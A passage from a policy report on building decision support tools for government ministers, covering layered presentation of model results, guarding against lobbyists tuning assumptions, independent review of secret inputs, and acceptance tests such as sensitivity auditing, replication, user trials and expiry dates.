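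The second layer lets advisers change the assumptions that could reverse the advice, and no others. In this example there are two, the chance of fast progress and the chance that the trigger works. If there are no false alarms, the average saving from choosing D over B is £11 billion × p × q − £1 billion, where p and q are those two chances. The tool could begin with a table of results, so that an adviser sees the overall pattern before moving any sliders:

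| Chance of fast progress | Trigger works 50% of the time | Trigger works 75% of the time | Trigger always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −£560m | −£340m | −£120m |
| 20% | £100m | £650m | £1.2bn |
| 40% | £1.2bn | £2.3bn | £3.4bn |

Adjustable assumptions also help people get the answer they want. In the audit formula, audits prevent £600 million of losses and cost £300 million. To reverse that result by changing one input, a lobbyist would have to halve one of the four inputs behind the benefit or double the cost, which people would notice. But the lobbyist could instead lower each of those four inputs by 14 per cent and raise the cost by 14 per cent. The benefit would fall to £328 million and the cost would rise to £342 million, so audits would no longer look worthwhile, although every input would still seem reasonable.

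A decision support tool can make it harder for users to adjust assumptions until they get the result they want. It can save every set of assumptions and print the changes beside any result a user exports. It should also show how far the settings, taken together, are from the defaults. If a user has changed five assumptions and all five changes weaken the case for audits, a minister can then ask why.

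The third layer holds the full code, data, assumptions log and record of comments, with a version number that also appears on the first page. The software should produce the first page's figures directly from this version, because if staff copy them by hand, they will eventually differ from the model's.

Some inputs will be secret, but the ministry can publish made-up substitutes so that outsiders can run the code. An independent panel with security clearance, like the one proposed earlier for secret evidence, can run the same code on the real inputs and publish whether the preferred option stays the same. The panel should not include anyone from the team that built the tool.

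Even such limited answers can reveal a secret if there are enough of them. If the panel reports whether a secret number is above or below a chosen value, ten well-chosen questions can narrow the range of possible values to about a thousandth of its original size. The ministry should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit their number.

Layers do not remove every conflict. A minister who reads only the first page still relies on others to have checked the third. If only technical experts open the second, they may dominate the meeting, as they did in the exercise with the 16 officials. A briefing beforehand, in which less expert members change an assumption themselves and see the effect, could reduce that problem.

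### Acceptance tests

Before it relies on a tool, a ministry should agree on tests with whoever is building it. The thresholds below are suggestions for a tool of moderate size:

| Test | Condition for acceptance |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | The first page lists the smallest plausible changes that would reverse the advice |
| Sensitivity auditing | Reviewers from outside the team have questioned the purpose and framing of the model, and the team has replied in writing |
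| Replication | An outside analyst gets the same ranking of options within a week, without help |
| User trial | At least 80 per cent of officials answer the main questions correctly after ten minutes |
| Expiry date | The tool marks its advice as out of date after a stated day |
| Named owner | One official has the authority to correct or withdraw the tool |

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the results change when the inputs change. Analysts should vary the inputs together as well as one at a time, because changing five inputs by 14 per cent each can reverse an audit result even when changing any one of them by that much would not. They should also repeat the analysis with each rival model.

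Andrea Saltelli and colleagues developed sensitivity auditing, which extends scrutiny to the whole modelling process. Reviewers ask who paid for the model, which assumptions are unstated, and whether the analysts have answered the question that matters to the people affected. They also look for precision that the evidence cannot support. A sensitivity analysis of the audit formula would show that the catch rate matters, whereas reviewers conducting a sensitivity audit might ask why the ministry compared audits only with doing nothing, and not with a duty to report incidents.

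Replication catches coding errors and missing instructions. It cannot show that the advice is right, since an outside analyst who runs a flawed model correctly will reproduce the flaw. For a very costly decision, the ministry could pay a second team to build a new model from the written description without seeing the code. Differences between the two models would expose assumptions that the description leaves out.

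In the user trial, officials should answer questions with right answers, such as which option is best if the chance of fast progress is 5 per cent. Asking only whether they like the tool would not reveal that a popular chart is misleading. The trial should also include a planted error, as SaferAI's test of its expert reviewer did, to see whether users notice it.

Comparing two designs takes more people than most ministries would expect. Suppose half of officials understand the old page and 80 per cent understand the new one. A trial would need about 40 officials in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With eight in each group, the chance would be about 25 per cent. There are too few ministers for this, but their advisers and private office staff could take part. Each person could also use both designs, on different questions.

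The expiry date should depend on the fastest-changing input. If an AI capability is now at 40 per cent of the level that would reverse the advice and doubles every four months, it will reach that level in a little over five months, or in less than five if it doubles every 3.6 months. An expiry date four months away would be sensible in either case, and the ministry should bring it forward if new measurements show faster progress.

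The owner should be a senior official in the ministry, not the company that supplied the software. That person needs a budget for updates and should sign each new version. Officials change jobs often, so the ministry should not let an owner leave until a successor has accepted the tool in writing. The first page should list the owner's contact details so that outsiders can report errors.
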